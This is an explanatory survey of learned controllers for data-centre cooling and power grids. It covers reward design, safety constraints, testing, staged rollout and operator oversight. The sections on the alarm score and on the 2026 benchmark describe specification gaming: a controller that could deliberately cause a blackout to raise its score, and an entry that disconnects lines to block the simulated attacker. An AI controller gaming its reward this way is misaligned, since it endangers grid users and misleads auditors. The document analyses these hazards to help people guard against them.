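In such a plant, chilled water circulates through the buildings and absorbs heat from the air. Large refrigeration machines called chillers move this heat into a second loop of water, the condenser water, which cooling towers cool outdoors by evaporation. The existing controller, called the sequence of operations, is a set of written rules for turning machines on and off and choosing setpoints, which are target values for simpler controllers inside the equipment to maintain. BCOOLER chose the setpoints instead but left those inner controllers in place.

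Every five minutes, BCOOLER receives 50 measurements, which the engineers selected from 176, and chooses values for 12 settings. These include the water temperature at each of three chillers, the flow of condenser water, and the numbers of pumps and cooling towers to run. The reward is the negative of the energy the plant uses in those five minutes.

The networks learn to predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes from a set of measurements and settings. They also predict the highest or lowest value that each of 24 sensor readings that are subject to limits will reach in that time. Luo and colleagues used a fixed horizon instead of a discount factor, partly because facility managers find it easier to understand.

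A fixed 15-minute horizon leaves out everything that happens later. Stopping a chiller lowers power use immediately, but the building may warm up over the next hour. Frequent starts and stops are also a problem, so the managers let each chiller switch on and off at most once every two hours. A network with a 15-minute horizon cannot predict whether the remaining chillers will provide enough cooling for two hours.

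The engineers dealt with this by not letting the networks make decisions with slow effects. They wrote rules, based on expert advice and past data, for how many chillers to run, and let BCOOLER choose the other settings. They also kept the order in which the chillers take turns out of BCOOLER's control, because the constraints on that order concern how evenly the machines run over several weeks. This is a sensible fix for scope misspecification, but it works only for slow effects that somebody has already noticed.

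### Searching through 100,000 actions

BCOOLER lists possible actions, predicts the result of each and picks one, all within about a minute. It has no policy network that outputs an action directly. Of the 12 settings, seven are continuous and five take whole-number values. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, combining them with every combination of the whole-number settings gives $4^7 \times 432$, or about seven million, possible actions. Removing those that break a limit on the settings themselves leaves about 100,000.

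The next step removes actions that would probably push a sensor reading over its limit. Ten networks make each prediction. They have the same design and the same training data, but they start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. If $\mu$ is the average of their predictions for a reading, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between them and $u$ is the upper limit, an action stays on the list only if

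$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u.$$

The margin $\alpha\sigma$ is wider where the ten predictions differ more. The table gives an example for a water temperature with a limit of 45°F.

| Predicted temperature | Standard deviation | With a margin of one deviation | With a margin of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44.0 | 0.5 | 44.5, kept | 45.0, kept |
| 44.3 | 0.6 | 44.9, kept | 45.5, dropped |
| 44.5 | 0.6 | 45.1, dropped | 45.7, dropped |

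With a margin of two standard deviations, the first action just passes and the third is well over the limit. Luo and colleagues used a margin of one in the live tests, so the second action would have stayed on the list.

BCOOLER usually chooses the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar margin for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, about 14 a day, it instead subtracts the margin and chooses at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. This produces useful training data by favouring actions that might save energy but whose effects are still uncertain. These actions must pass the same filter as all others. The networks are small, with 128 units in each hidden layer, and the engineers retrain them every day.

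The filter keeps readings within their limits only if the predictions are right. The standard deviation measures how much the ten predictions differ, not how wrong they are. If a faulty sensor supplied the training data, all ten networks could predict the same wrong temperature, and the margin would be close to zero.

### Getting the limits from the facility managers

Luo and colleagues considered adding a penalty to the reward for each broken limit. A penalty could reflect the managers' tolerance for small violations, but the engineers found it very hard to get specific penalty values from them. The engineers also wanted to avoid the careful tuning a policy network would need to satisfy so many limits at once.

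Unlike a temperature limit, a reward for low temperatures also keeps encouraging cooling after the plant is cold enough. *LC-Opt*, a simulated benchmark by Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025), is based on the liquid cooling of the Frontier supercomputer. It rewards one learner for low server temperatures and another for low power use in the cooling towers. The first learner's reward rises with every degree of cooling, even when the servers don't need it. A temperature limit stops affecting the choice of action once the plant is safely within it.

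Eliciting the limits was slow work too. Luo and colleagues found that a manager could easily look at a situation and say whether something was wrong, but struggled to list every such situation in advance. After many discussions, the list had 59 constraints on the settings, which BCOOLER had to satisfy every time, and 24 on the sensor readings, which it could only predict. Some were simple caps. One of the 24 changed with conditions at the plant, and in simplified notation it was

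$$t \le \min\left(C,\; T(x) + 3\right).$$

The measured water temperature $t$ may be up to three degrees above a target $T(x)$ but never above a cap $C$. The target changes linearly between two values as another quantity $x$ moves across a set range, and is constant outside it. For example, suppose $x$ is the outdoor temperature, the target falls from 48°F to 42°F as the weather warms from 60°F to 80°F, and the cap is 50°F. A manager probably thinks of this as keeping the water colder on hot days, within reason. On a 70°F day, the target is 45°F, so the limit is 48°F. On a 60°F day, the target plus three would be 51°F, so the 50°F cap applies instead.

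With so many interacting limits, some combinations left no permitted action. BCOOLER then returned control to the old rule-based controller while the engineers worked out which limits conflicted and asked Trane which ones the plant needed. Other limits were so tight that the old controller broke them too. The engineers also compared the two controllers' choices, and several times found that the old controller had taken an action BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. Trane and the engineers then relaxed the limits.

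These checks mainly find limits that are too strict, because it is easy to spot an empty list of actions or a limit that forbids what the plant did safely last year. People notice a missing limit only when a machine is damaged, a tenant complains or somebody watching the plant feels uneasy. Being able to stop the controller for any reason therefore matters even with 83 written constraints. Both DeepMind and the building management provider could disable BCOOLER by hand, and the system also disabled it automatically after a large enough violation. Trane then had to flip a switch to let it resume.

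### Predictions that ignored the action

Networks trained on almost a year of data from the old controller predicted energy use accurately, but changing the settings in their input often didn't change the prediction. The old rules had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict well from the weather and the building's load alone. Such a network is useless for control because it predicts the same energy use for a wasteful action and an efficient one.

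The usual measure of accuracy couldn't reveal this, so Luo and colleagues wrote unit tests, a programming term for small checks of one behaviour at a time. Each test takes a recorded situation, changes only one setting, and compares the change in the prediction with the change engineers expect. For example, the plant's records showed that running two chillers instead of one wastes energy at a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW) but saves energy at 800 tons. A useful network should predict that adding the second chiller raises energy use at 200 tons and lowers it at 800.

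The engineers collected a few dozen such relationships, drawing on expert knowledge and checking them against past data. They combined the tests into a single score,

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{mean}_r\left[\operatorname{mean}_d \frac{\left|\hat\delta_{d,r} - \delta_{d,r}\right|}{n_r}\right],$$

where $\hat\delta_{d,r}$ is the predicted change for relationship $r$ in situation $d$, $\delta_{d,r}$ is the expected change, and $n_r$ puts the relationships on a common scale. Suppose stopping a chiller should save 40 kW and $n_r$ is 20 kW. A network that predicts no change scores 2 on that test, and one that predicts a saving of 35 kW scores 0.25. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

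Two changes improved the networks. First, the engineers gave each group of predictions only the inputs relevant to it. A prediction of water flow, for instance, relied on the flow setpoint and a few nearby measurements. They accepted that this sometimes made the ordinary accuracy worse. Second, they stopped training on the old controller's data, although they had about ten times as much of it as they had from BCOOLER. They suspected that the old controller's fixed rules had made settings and conditions change together so consistently that the networks couldn't separate the effect of an extra condenser pump, for example, from the effect of the conditions.

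Unit tests are one of the few checks in these cases that a building engineer could read and dispute without knowing about neural networks. But they cover only relationships that experts already understand, and they change one setting at a time, while much of the saving comes from changing several together. The test score also became less independent evidence once the engineers used it to guide the design of the networks.

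### Sensors that drift

BCOOLER learned to correct for miscalibrated sensors. In one example from Luo and colleagues, the 45°F limit on supply water applied to a main sensor's reading, but each chiller used its own sensor to control its temperature. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main one, so setting that chiller to 45°F produced water that the main sensor measured as 43°F, colder than necessary. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, and the main sensor read 45°F.

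Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is one if the main sensor was right. But if the chiller's sensor was right, the water was at 47°F, two degrees above the limit the manager intended. The constraint applies to a sensor reading, which is itself a proxy for the water's temperature. The old rule would have kept the water at or below 45°F whichever sensor was right, but it would have wasted some energy.

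Recalibration can also cause problems. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, a setting of 47°F would produce water that both sensors measured as 47°F, but most of the networks' training data would predate the correction. After 50 days of records, one new day makes up only 2% of the data, so the networks might take a while to adjust even with daily retraining. An operator can reduce this risk by telling the people who run the controller before anyone recalibrates a sensor.

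When the engineers checked the data, they found other faults, such as stuck sensors, impossible readings and measurements in different units from the constraints that used them. A mismatch of units is especially dangerous, because a limit of 45 degrees is much hotter in Celsius than in Fahrenheit. The engineers drew up a checklist at the first site, which made the work much quicker at the second. During live control, automatic checks caught many of these problems, but people found others only by watching the controller closely or noticing that the plant had dropped out of AI control.

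### Testing on alternate days

Weather and occupancy strongly affect cooling energy, so comparing energy use before and after installation can mislead. Luo and colleagues instead alternated daily between BCOOLER and the old rules for three months at each site. They left out the two hours after each switch, when the previous controller's effects might linger. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

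An example shows why the grouping matters. Suppose the old rules use 100 kW in mild hours and 200 kW in hot ones, and the learned controller uses 90 kW and 190 kW. If the learned controller happens to run for 70 mild hours and 30 hot ones, it averages 120 kW. If the old rules run for 50 of each, they average 150 kW, so the learned controller appears to save 20%. Within the groups, it saves 10% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones. Weighting these savings by the shares of all hours that were mild (60%) and hot (40%) gives a saving of 8%.

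BCOOLER saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other. These results are much better evidence than the before-and-after comparison at Google. The old rules were also a fairly strong baseline because engineers had tuned them while preparing the sites, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant.

However, the annual saving could be lower. Both tests took place between seasons, and BCOOLER saved least in hot weather under high load, because the machines were already running near full capacity and left it few choices. Savings also grew during the test, but better training data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather could each have contributed. The engineers also could not separate the effects of their many design choices, because testing each one would have taken months of alternating days.

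BCOOLER stayed within the managers' limits about as often as the old rules did, and Luo and colleagues conclude from this that occupants were as comfortable as before. Room temperatures and the number of complaints on the days each controller ran would have tested comfort more directly.

### Other live systems

In 2024, Meta described a controller that sets only how much outside air the fans supply to a data centre. Most of the company's existing data centres cool their servers with outside air and evaporating water, and keep the air between 65°F and 85°F at 13 to 80% relative humidity. Moving less air saves fan energy. In hot or dry weather it also saves water, because there is less air to cool or humidify.

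Meta judged it too risky to let a controller learn on the live plant, so it trained the controller in a simulator based on the physics of the building. Training starts from a situation in the historical record. The algorithm samples possible airflow settings, simulates the result of each, and trains the policy to imitate the settings that earn the best reward. Unlike BCOOLER's engineers, who had no accurate simulator, Meta could also train on conditions that its data centres had not yet experienced, although this helps only if the simulator is accurate in those conditions.

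Meta's pilot began in one region in 2021. Over the next couple of years it reduced supply-fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and Meta says temperatures always stayed within the permitted range. The company has since been extending the method to its other existing data centres.

Offline learning trains a controller on past records without experimenting on the plant. Jadhav and Liu cite Zhan and colleagues (2025) for savings of 14 to 21% from an offline method in a production data centre. The result is encouraging, especially given the trouble BCOOLER's engineers had with records produced under fixed rules. An operator who wants to use the method should first check whether the plant's records contain enough variation in the settings to learn from.

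*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* describes a newer design that puts a simulator inside the control loop. It was developed by Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba. Sensors continually update a digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant. Several learned policies each propose an action, and the twin simulates the results. The system replaces any unsafe proposal with the nearest permitted action, and an engineer can then approve the choice, change it or switch to a cautious policy. In case studies on the cooling system of a real data centre, the method used up to 4.09% less energy than conventional control without breaching the service agreement.

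| System | What fell | Reported reduction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, direct control | Energy per unit of cooling | About 30% | Records from before AI control |
| BCOOLER | Energy used by the chiller plant | About 9% and 13% | Tuned rules on alternate days |
| Meta | Supply-fan energy | 20% | Original airflow setting |
| DCVerse | Energy | Up to 4.09% | Conventional control |

The methods can't be ranked by these percentages, because the percentages measure different things against different baselines. The whole field has this problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) cites a review in which the savings reported for machine learning ranged from about 2 to 89%. A small reduction at a plant that was already well run may be a greater achievement than a large one at a neglected plant.

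### Water, wear and energy used elsewhere

Each reward function also leaves out some harmful side effects. BCOOLER often set the condenser water temperature lower than the old rules did. This increased the cooling towers' power use but reduced the chillers' by more, so the plant's total fell. The towers also lose water to evaporation, which neither the reward nor the published savings includes. Water use may have risen or fallen, and an operator in a dry region would want to know which before calling the change efficient.

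Ullah and colleagues examined 28 studies of data centre control and found none that accounted for water withdrawal or the carbon emitted in making the equipment. Only five ran on physical hardware or at a production site, while 18 used only simulation. One person classified the papers from their abstracts, so the review may have missed a study that discussed water only in its main text. Meta's report does include water, but the same change saves both water and energy. A case where saving energy uses more water would be a harder test, because someone would have to decide how much extra water use to accept for each kilowatt-hour saved.

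The measured saving also depends on which equipment is metered. BCOOLER's reward covers the chiller plant but not the fans that blow air through the buildings. Warmer chilled water saves energy at the chillers, but the fans may then have to move more air to provide the same cooling. The upper limit on water temperature restricts this effect but does not measure it. Meta's 20% figure likewise covers the supply fans but not the servers' own fans, which can speed up when the air around them gets warmer. Metering the whole building would show whether total energy use fell.

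Starts and stops age a chiller, and abrupt changes strain pumps and valves, but this wear may not show during a three-month test. The two-hour rule for chillers and limits on how quickly settings may change can both protect equipment. Jadhav and Liu estimated how rate-of-change limits affect energy savings in a simulation of Frontier's cooling system, using conventional optimisation rather than learning. The best settings saved 30.1% of cooling energy without the limits and 27.8% with them. If the same holds elsewhere, the limits reduce energy savings only slightly, and an operator has a good reason to impose them before training starts.

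Ullah and colleagues also point out that efficient cooling makes computing cheaper, which may lead people to buy more of it. None of the control studies they examined included this effect. A plant controller could not sensibly include it, but a company that reports its savings as an environmental benefit should consider it.

### Shadow mode and staged rollout

In shadow mode, a learned controller receives live sensor data and chooses actions while the old controller continues to run the plant. The operator records and compares both controllers' choices. Trane's set-up made this possible because BCOOLER sent recommendations as soon as it was ready, but they had no effect on the plant until a person switched on AI control.

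Shadow mode takes few resources and catches many basic faults, including missing data, wrong units and empty lists of actions. It also gives engineers time to investigate why the controller recommends an unusual action. But it can't show what that action would do. If the old rules keep the condenser water at 75°F and the learned controller recommends 70°F, the next reading still reflects 75°F. After a month, the operator has thousands of such differences on record but no measurement of what would have happened at 70°F.

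A staged rollout fills this gap gradually. The operator gives the learned controller more authority, or control over more of the plant, only after it has performed acceptably in the previous stage.

| Stage | Who or what sets the equipment | What the operator can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The old controller | Faulty data, missing actions and strange choices | How the plant responds to the new choices |
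| Recommendations | Staff, with advice from the learned controller | The effect of advice that staff accept | The effect of advice that staff reject |
| Direct control within narrow limits | The learned controller | The plant's response and the energy saved | Behaviour closer to the real limits |
| Wider limits or more sites | The learned controller | Performance in more varied conditions | Conditions that have not yet occurred |

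Google followed much of this path when it moved from recommendations to direct control within narrow limits, and Meta limited the number of data centres at risk by running its pilot in a single region. The recommendation stage is hard to sustain. Google's staff found it laborious, and a controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. People asked to approve each one would probably stop reading them. Approval works better for unusual actions, such as a setting far outside what the old rules have used in similar weather.

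Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI-based decisions in data centres fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. Keeping the old controller in working order and having staff practise switching back to it can restore some of that trust. Google and Trane both kept their written control rules ready to take over, which also gave them a baseline for comparison.

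The length of each stage should depend on the conditions the plant has run in. A controller that starts in March can run for ten weeks without a hot afternoon at full load. BCOOLER had the least room to save energy in those conditions, and the plant would have the least spare capacity to correct a mistake. An operator could keep the narrow limits until the plant has been through such an afternoon, a sensor recalibration and at least one handover back to the old rules.

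## Power grid controllers that advise the control room

Google moved its cooling controller from advice to direct control partly because staff found the recommendations laborious to apply. Companies that run high-voltage grids have more reason to be cautious, since one bad switching action can start a chain of failures that blacks out a region. Researchers who work with these companies therefore mostly design learned controllers as assistants that recommend actions to control room operators. A badly chosen reward can still produce bad advice, and operators have to work out when to doubt it.

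### Flows, limits and the N-1 rule

A transmission grid carries power from generators to towns and factories over lines that meet at substations. Current heats a line, so each line has a thermal limit, and engineers describe its loading as a percentage of that limit. If a line stays overloaded too long, protective equipment disconnects it. Its power immediately shifts to other lines, which may then overload.

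Power divides among all available routes according to the laws of physics, so operators can't send it down a chosen line, but they can change the flows in three main ways. Redispatching makes one generator produce more and another less. Curtailment makes a wind or solar farm produce less than it could. Switching changes the grid's layout, or topology, by disconnecting a line or dividing the equipment at a substation between two separate metal bars, called busbars.

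Redispatching and curtailment are expensive because they disrupt the plans of the companies that own the generators. Switching costs almost nothing, but it offers far too many choices to try them all. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, who introduced a set of simulated grid tasks in *RL2Grid* (2025), count the ways to split a substation with $L$ lines, $G$ generators and $D$ points of demand as

$$N = 2^{L+G+D-1} - 2^{G+D} - 1.$$

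A substation with four lines, two generators and one point of demand has $64 - 8 - 1 = 55$ possible configurations. Some substations in larger grids have more than 65,000.

Operators must also follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the failure of any single component. They therefore have to consider the flows that would follow each possible failure as well as the present flows, because a grid can break the rule even when every line is well within its limit.

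### The competitions and their simulator

RTE, the French transmission operator, developed the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, held every year from 2019 to 2023, to test automatic controllers on this problem. Entrants submitted controllers, which the organisers ran on a simulated grid. Each controller acted every five minutes and had to keep the grid working for days or weeks.

The simulator, Grid2Op, is open-source software from RTE. It calculates power flows after each action, limits how fast generators can change their output, and makes controllers wait before they switch the same equipment again. In some competitions, a program called the opponent disconnects lines without warning. The run ends in a blackout if the grid can no longer meet demand.

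The first competition used a grid with 14 substations, and later ones used grids with 36 or 118. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, calls the 118-substation grid real-size, but Marchesini and colleagues point out that real systems can have thousands of connection points.

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) note in *Learning to Run Power Networks* that several top-three competition entries relied on written expert rules or exhaustive search instead of reinforcement learning. Even the learned entries usually include some rules, such as one that lets the controller act only when a line is close to its limit.

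### What the rewards leave out

Designers have tried many rewards for this task, and most of them build on one or more of four measurements.

| Reward | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Total line margin | Spare capacity, added up over the lines | Which line is short of capacity, and what a failure would do |
| Highest loading | How close the busiest line is to its limit | The other lines, and what a failure would do |
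| Survival time | Steps completed before a blackout | How narrowly the grid survived, and at what cost |
| Operating cost | Redispatching and energy lost as heat | Risk, and wear on the switches |

RL2Grid combines three of them in a weighted sum,

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}.$$

The overload term adds up the spare capacity on all lines, counting an overload as negative. Spare capacity on several lightly loaded lines can therefore offset an overload on a busy one in the total.

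For switching tasks, Marchesini and colleagues used grid search to set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and the other two weights to 0.3. They tuned the weights along with technical settings such as the learning rate, so the weight on cost does not reflect a judgement of how much money a safer grid is worth. They used the same search to set the discount factor to 0.9 per five-minute step. A blackout three hours away therefore counts for about 2% as much as an immediate one, although the task is to keep the grid running for a month.

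Zetto and colleagues compared six rewards on the 14-substation grid. Their controller was based on AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future actions. With a simple reward for survival, the controller lasted an average of 7,937 of the 8,064 steps, or 98.4%. It lasted only 4,484 steps with a reward combining several aims and 6,705 with one based on energy losses, although training with the energy-loss reward was slower and had not finished within the time allowed.

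These results favour simple rewards, but the researchers judged the controllers by survival, and only the survival reward matched that test exactly. An operator who also cares about cost or safety margins would need to measure those separately before choosing the survival reward.

Some of an operator's preferences are hard to express as a formula. *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds occasional feedback from a language model to a reward based on the physics of the grid. Human experts inspect and correct the model's questionable judgements during training. The feedback can bring in aims that the formula omits, but the language model's judgement then becomes another proxy that somebody has to check.

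### Why the lowest loading can be the wrong choice

Suppose the busiest line on a grid is at 98% of its limit and the controller can choose between two switching actions. Action A reduces the highest loading to 70%, while action B reduces it to 85%. A controller rewarded for keeping present loading low picks A.

The operator also has to check what would happen if a line failed. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, use a standard approximation for this. If line $e$ fails while carrying a flow $f_e$, the flow on line $\ell$ becomes

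$$f_\ell^{\text{after}} = f_\ell + L_{\ell,e}\,f_e,$$

where $L_{\ell,e}$ is the share of the lost flow that moves to line $\ell$. Suppose the share is one half under both actions, and line $\ell$ has a limit of 100 MW.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loading at present | 70% | 85% |
| Present flow on line $\ell$ | 65 MW | 52 MW |
| Present flow on line $e$ | 130 MW | 90 MW |
| Flow on line $\ell$ if line $e$ fails | 130 MW | 97 MW |
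| Loading of line $\ell$ if line $e$ fails | 130% | 97% |

Action A relieves the busiest line by sending more power through line $e$. If line $e$ then fails, line $\ell$ will be at 130% of its limit. Under action B, the same failure would put line $\ell$ at 97% of its limit. If no other single failure under B would push a line above 97%, the operator picks B, even though the highest line loading before any failure is lower under A.

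Using the average loading in the reward, weighted by the probability of failure, would not necessarily help. If line $e$ has a probability $p$ of failing, the average loading is $70 + 60p$ for A and $85 + 12p$ for B. B has the lower average only when $p$ is above about 31%, and lines fail far less often than that. The N-1 rule avoids the problem because it is a constraint, in the sense used for cooling plants, rather than a penalty in the reward. It requires every result to be acceptable, however unlikely the failure.

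Checking the rule takes a lot of calculation, which helps explain why designers often base the reward on present loading instead. With 300 possible actions on a grid of 186 lines, a complete check would need 55,800 predictions every five minutes. Approximations make this faster, and a controller can rule out many actions before checking the rest.

The common rule that keeps the controller idle when loading is low makes the problem worse. One version in RL2Grid lets the controller act only if a line's loading is above 95%. After action A, the highest loading is 70%, so the controller would do nothing about the danger to line $\ell$ until line $e$ had failed.

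Training against an opponent that disconnects lines gives the controller some reason to prepare for outages, but is not the same as applying the N-1 rule. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that random failures are not an exhaustive check. In the 2021 competition, the opponent could attack only ten lines, one at a time, so a controller could score well and still be vulnerable to the loss of any other line.

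### A competition that rewarded timely alarms

A controller that sometimes fails can still be useful if it warns people early enough. The 2021 competition tested this idea, as its organisers describe in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021). The controller had to run a grid as before, but it could also send an alarm when it had low confidence that its actions would work. Each alarm identified the region, out of three, where the controller predicted trouble.

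The organisers wanted an alarm about 35 minutes before a blackout, which they considered enough time for an operator to study the problem. A warning in the last ten minutes would be too late, and one more than an hour ahead would not be specific enough.

An attention budget also limited the number of alarms. Each alarm used one unit, and the controller regained 1.5 units per day while it sent no alarms, up to a maximum of three. It could therefore send three alarms in quick succession, but then had to wait 16 hours before sending another.

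Each controller received an alarm score for every simulated week. A week without a blackout earned the maximum of 100, and a blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. If the controller gave a valid warning $m$ minutes before the blackout, the score was

$$S = 100\,F\left[1 - \left(\frac{35-m}{25}\right)^2\right],$$

where $F$ is 1 for the right region and about 0.67 for the wrong one. Marot and colleagues print the formula without the square, but their published scores fit the squared version.

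| Warning before the blackout | Score with the right region | Score with the wrong region |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | −200 | −200 |
| 45 minutes | 84 | 56 |
| 35 minutes | 100 | 67 |
| 20 minutes | 64 | 43 |
| 15 minutes | 36 | 24 |

The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of operating the grid, including blackouts, made up the other 70%. The competition had about 100 participants, and the organisers tested the final entries on 24 simulated weeks.

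The two best controllers each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner, Xd_silly, gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts and had a total score of 57.5. The runner-up, SupremaciaChina, gave a valid warning before four of its eight and scored 47.6.

The winner combined a neural network with simulation to look up to four steps ahead. It raised an alarm only if it could not find a sequence of actions to relieve an overload. The runner-up planned less far ahead and reacted more readily to overloads, so it used up its alarm budget more often. In one week, it raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and did not have enough budget left to raise another when the danger became more immediate.

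Both controllers were poor at locating the problem. Judging by their scores, only one of their nine valid alarms named the right region, while random guesses would be right about a third of the time. Nine alarms are too few to show that the controllers did worse than chance, but an operator could not have relied on them to know where to look.

### Gaming the alarm score

The budget prevents the simplest trick, sounding the alarm constantly. In the long run, it allows one alarm every 16 hours. A controller that sends alarms at that rate has a valid warning in place for only 50 of every 960 minutes, so it would catch about 5% of blackouts that occurred at random times.

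A controller could also deliberately cause a blackout after sending an alarm. This makes no sense if it can survive the week, because survival earns the maximum alarm score and avoids the cost of a blackout. But suppose the controller has used its alarm budget, sent its last alarm 35 minutes ago and predicts that the grid will fail in two hours whatever it does. It scores 100 if it lets the grid fail now and the alarm named the right region, but −200 if it keeps the grid running for those two hours, because the alarm will have expired.

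The difference is 300 points on the alarm score, or 90 on the total for that week. Two more hours of operation out of 168 would probably add much less to the rest of the score. A controller trained to maximise the total could therefore learn to black out the grid early, which no operator would want.

Marot and colleagues looked for deliberate failures in the weeks that the winning controllers lost and found none. This is reassuring about those two controllers, but both took their grid actions from the winner of a 2020 competition, which was held before the alarm score existed. A controller whose actions were trained on that score would be a much stronger test.

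Controllers that fail in simple ways can also score well on the rate of valid alarms. Marot and colleagues gave the same alarm rules to a controller that never acted and to an expert system that used simulation to choose its actions. Both had a blackout in every one of 24 simulated months. With basic rules, the passive controller sent a valid alarm before 14 of its blackouts and the expert system before 10. When the researchers added a check of what would happen if certain lines failed, the counts rose to 21 for the passive controller and 13 for the expert system.

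The passive controller was easier to predict because an overload on a damaged grid nearly always led to a blackout without intervention. The expert system could fix many overloads, so raising alarms about those wasted its budget. An operator comparing assistants should therefore look at both how many blackouts remain and what share of them came with a warning.

The attention budget is itself a rough proxy for human attention. An alarm uses the same amount of the budget whether it is useful or false, and at any time of day. No operators took part in the simulation, so the score measures whether a warning arrived at a useful time, but not whether anyone would have understood it.

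### Benchmarks since 2025

RL2Grid provides 39 standard tasks, each lasting a simulated month. Marchesini and colleagues trained controllers on them using several common learning methods. The table shows the average share of the month that the grid survived under PPO, the method Pan and colleagues used for the highway merge. In these tests, the controller could choose from 50 switching actions.

| Simulated grid | PPO alone | PPO, idle at low loading | PPO, restores the original layout at low loading |
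|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, unexpected line failures | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, no unexpected failures | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, unexpected failures and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

Success on the smallest grid does not carry over to the larger ones. The researchers stopped each training run after 48 hours and used fairly basic methods, so learned controllers may be able to do better than these figures.

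On the 14-substation grid, Marchesini and colleagues also tried replacing some penalties with constraints, one on blackouts and disconnected areas and the other on overloaded lines. The controller kept the grid running for less time and broke the limits more severely than the versions without constraints. The researchers suggest that it had trouble learning to run the grid at all under these conditions.

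A 2026 competition run by AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the European Union, used a grid with 118 substations. It based 80% of the score on operating the grid and 20% on using the available renewable energy. Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered a controller without a learned policy. It proposes actions using written rules and optimisation, simulates their effects over the next ten minutes and picks the best. It completed 189 of the 208 test runs, so a controller can do well without learning.

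The same entry also exploited a flaw in the benchmark. The opponent could start an attack in a region only if all the lines on its target list there were working. So when loading was low enough, the controller disconnected one listed line in each region, which prevented new attacks.

On a real grid, disconnecting a line would not stop a storm from bringing down another, and it would usually leave fewer routes for the power. Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe the rule openly and explain that its effect depends on the benchmark. People found this shortcut by reading the rules, but a learned controller could find it by trial and error. An auditor would then see fewer outages and might conclude that the controller had made the grid safer. Testing the controller again with an opponent that ignores disconnected lines would expose the mistake.

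### Advice and automatic action in control rooms

The Dutch-German grid operator TenneT has put a tool called GridOptions into a control room. The tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and suggests switching actions to prevent overloads. It uses an optimisation method that searches for a varied set of good solutions, rather than reinforcement learning. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), the human operator keeps full control.

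TenneT's paper on the first version, *GridOptions tool*, describes benefits that were expected but not measured: finding new switching options, cutting the cost of relieving overloads, and making room for maintenance and new customers. Measuring them would require a record of what operators would have done without the tool, which shadow mode could provide for ordinary days.

Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, reviewed similar tools in a project on network topology optimisation. It found that the systems were still used only in test environments or for limited support in control rooms, and that a few grid operators were at an early stage of using machine learning. None of the systems could handle line limits, voltage and stability together automatically, accurately and at scale. NESO also found that detailed flow calculations were too slow to use during the day and that the interfaces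 were too basic for control rooms.

NESO still expects such tools to become a daily part of grid operation. According to its *Network Topology Optimisation* project, the best switching actions are harder to work out by hand when an operator has to combine two or three. That difficulty is a good reason to want advice, but it also makes the advice harder to check without another computer tool.

*Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* describes a German project with a similar goal. The researchers plan to speed up flow calculations with neural networks, choose grid layouts with reinforcement learning and other methods, and test the result on real grids. They hope to eventually build a recommender for control rooms.

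Some grids already use automatic switching that doesn't depend on learning. Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* distinguishes tools that recommend actions from autonomous control, and notes that existing protection schemes use switching to correct problems. Engineers can design such a scheme for a particular event and test its response in advance. A learned policy that chooses among thousands of layouts is much harder to test this way.

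### Whether operators check the advice

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can tell good advice from bad. Marot and colleagues warn that too many alarms can exhaust an operator's attention, and that a system that nearly always works can leave the operator too disengaged to take over when it fails.

The second problem is particularly serious on a grid because the controller may already have changed the layout. Before one blackout in the 2021 competition, the runner-up made a long series of switches that took the grid far from its usual layout. An operator who took over then would have had to understand an unfamiliar layout as well as the original problem. Marchesini and colleagues note that operators normally prefer the starting layout, so their rule for restoring it could make a handover easier.

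Direct evidence about how grid operators respond to advice from learned controllers is scarce. The competitions and RL2Grid tested controllers without people, so their scores don't measure whether operators would accept the advice or trust it too much. Marot and colleagues cite an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people playing the cooperative card game Hanabi could find even advanced AI partners frustrating. This suggests that skill alone doesn't make a good partner, but a card game is weak evidence about how operators would respond in a control room during a storm.

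A high acceptance rate would not show whether operators check the recommendations. If 95 out of 100 recommendations are sound, an operator who accepts all 100 without checking is right 95 times. Another operator who accepts 90 sound recommendations and rejects all five bad ones has a lower acceptance rate but is much safer. The control room could distinguish the two by including known bad recommendations in simulator training and recording how often each operator rejects them.

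How the advice is presented probably affects the result. GridOptions shows several options with evidence for and against each, so the operator can compare them. A single recommended action with an "accept" button makes it easier to agree without checking. In the earlier example, an assistant could show present loading next to the worst loading after a failure, so the operator would see at once why action B is safer.

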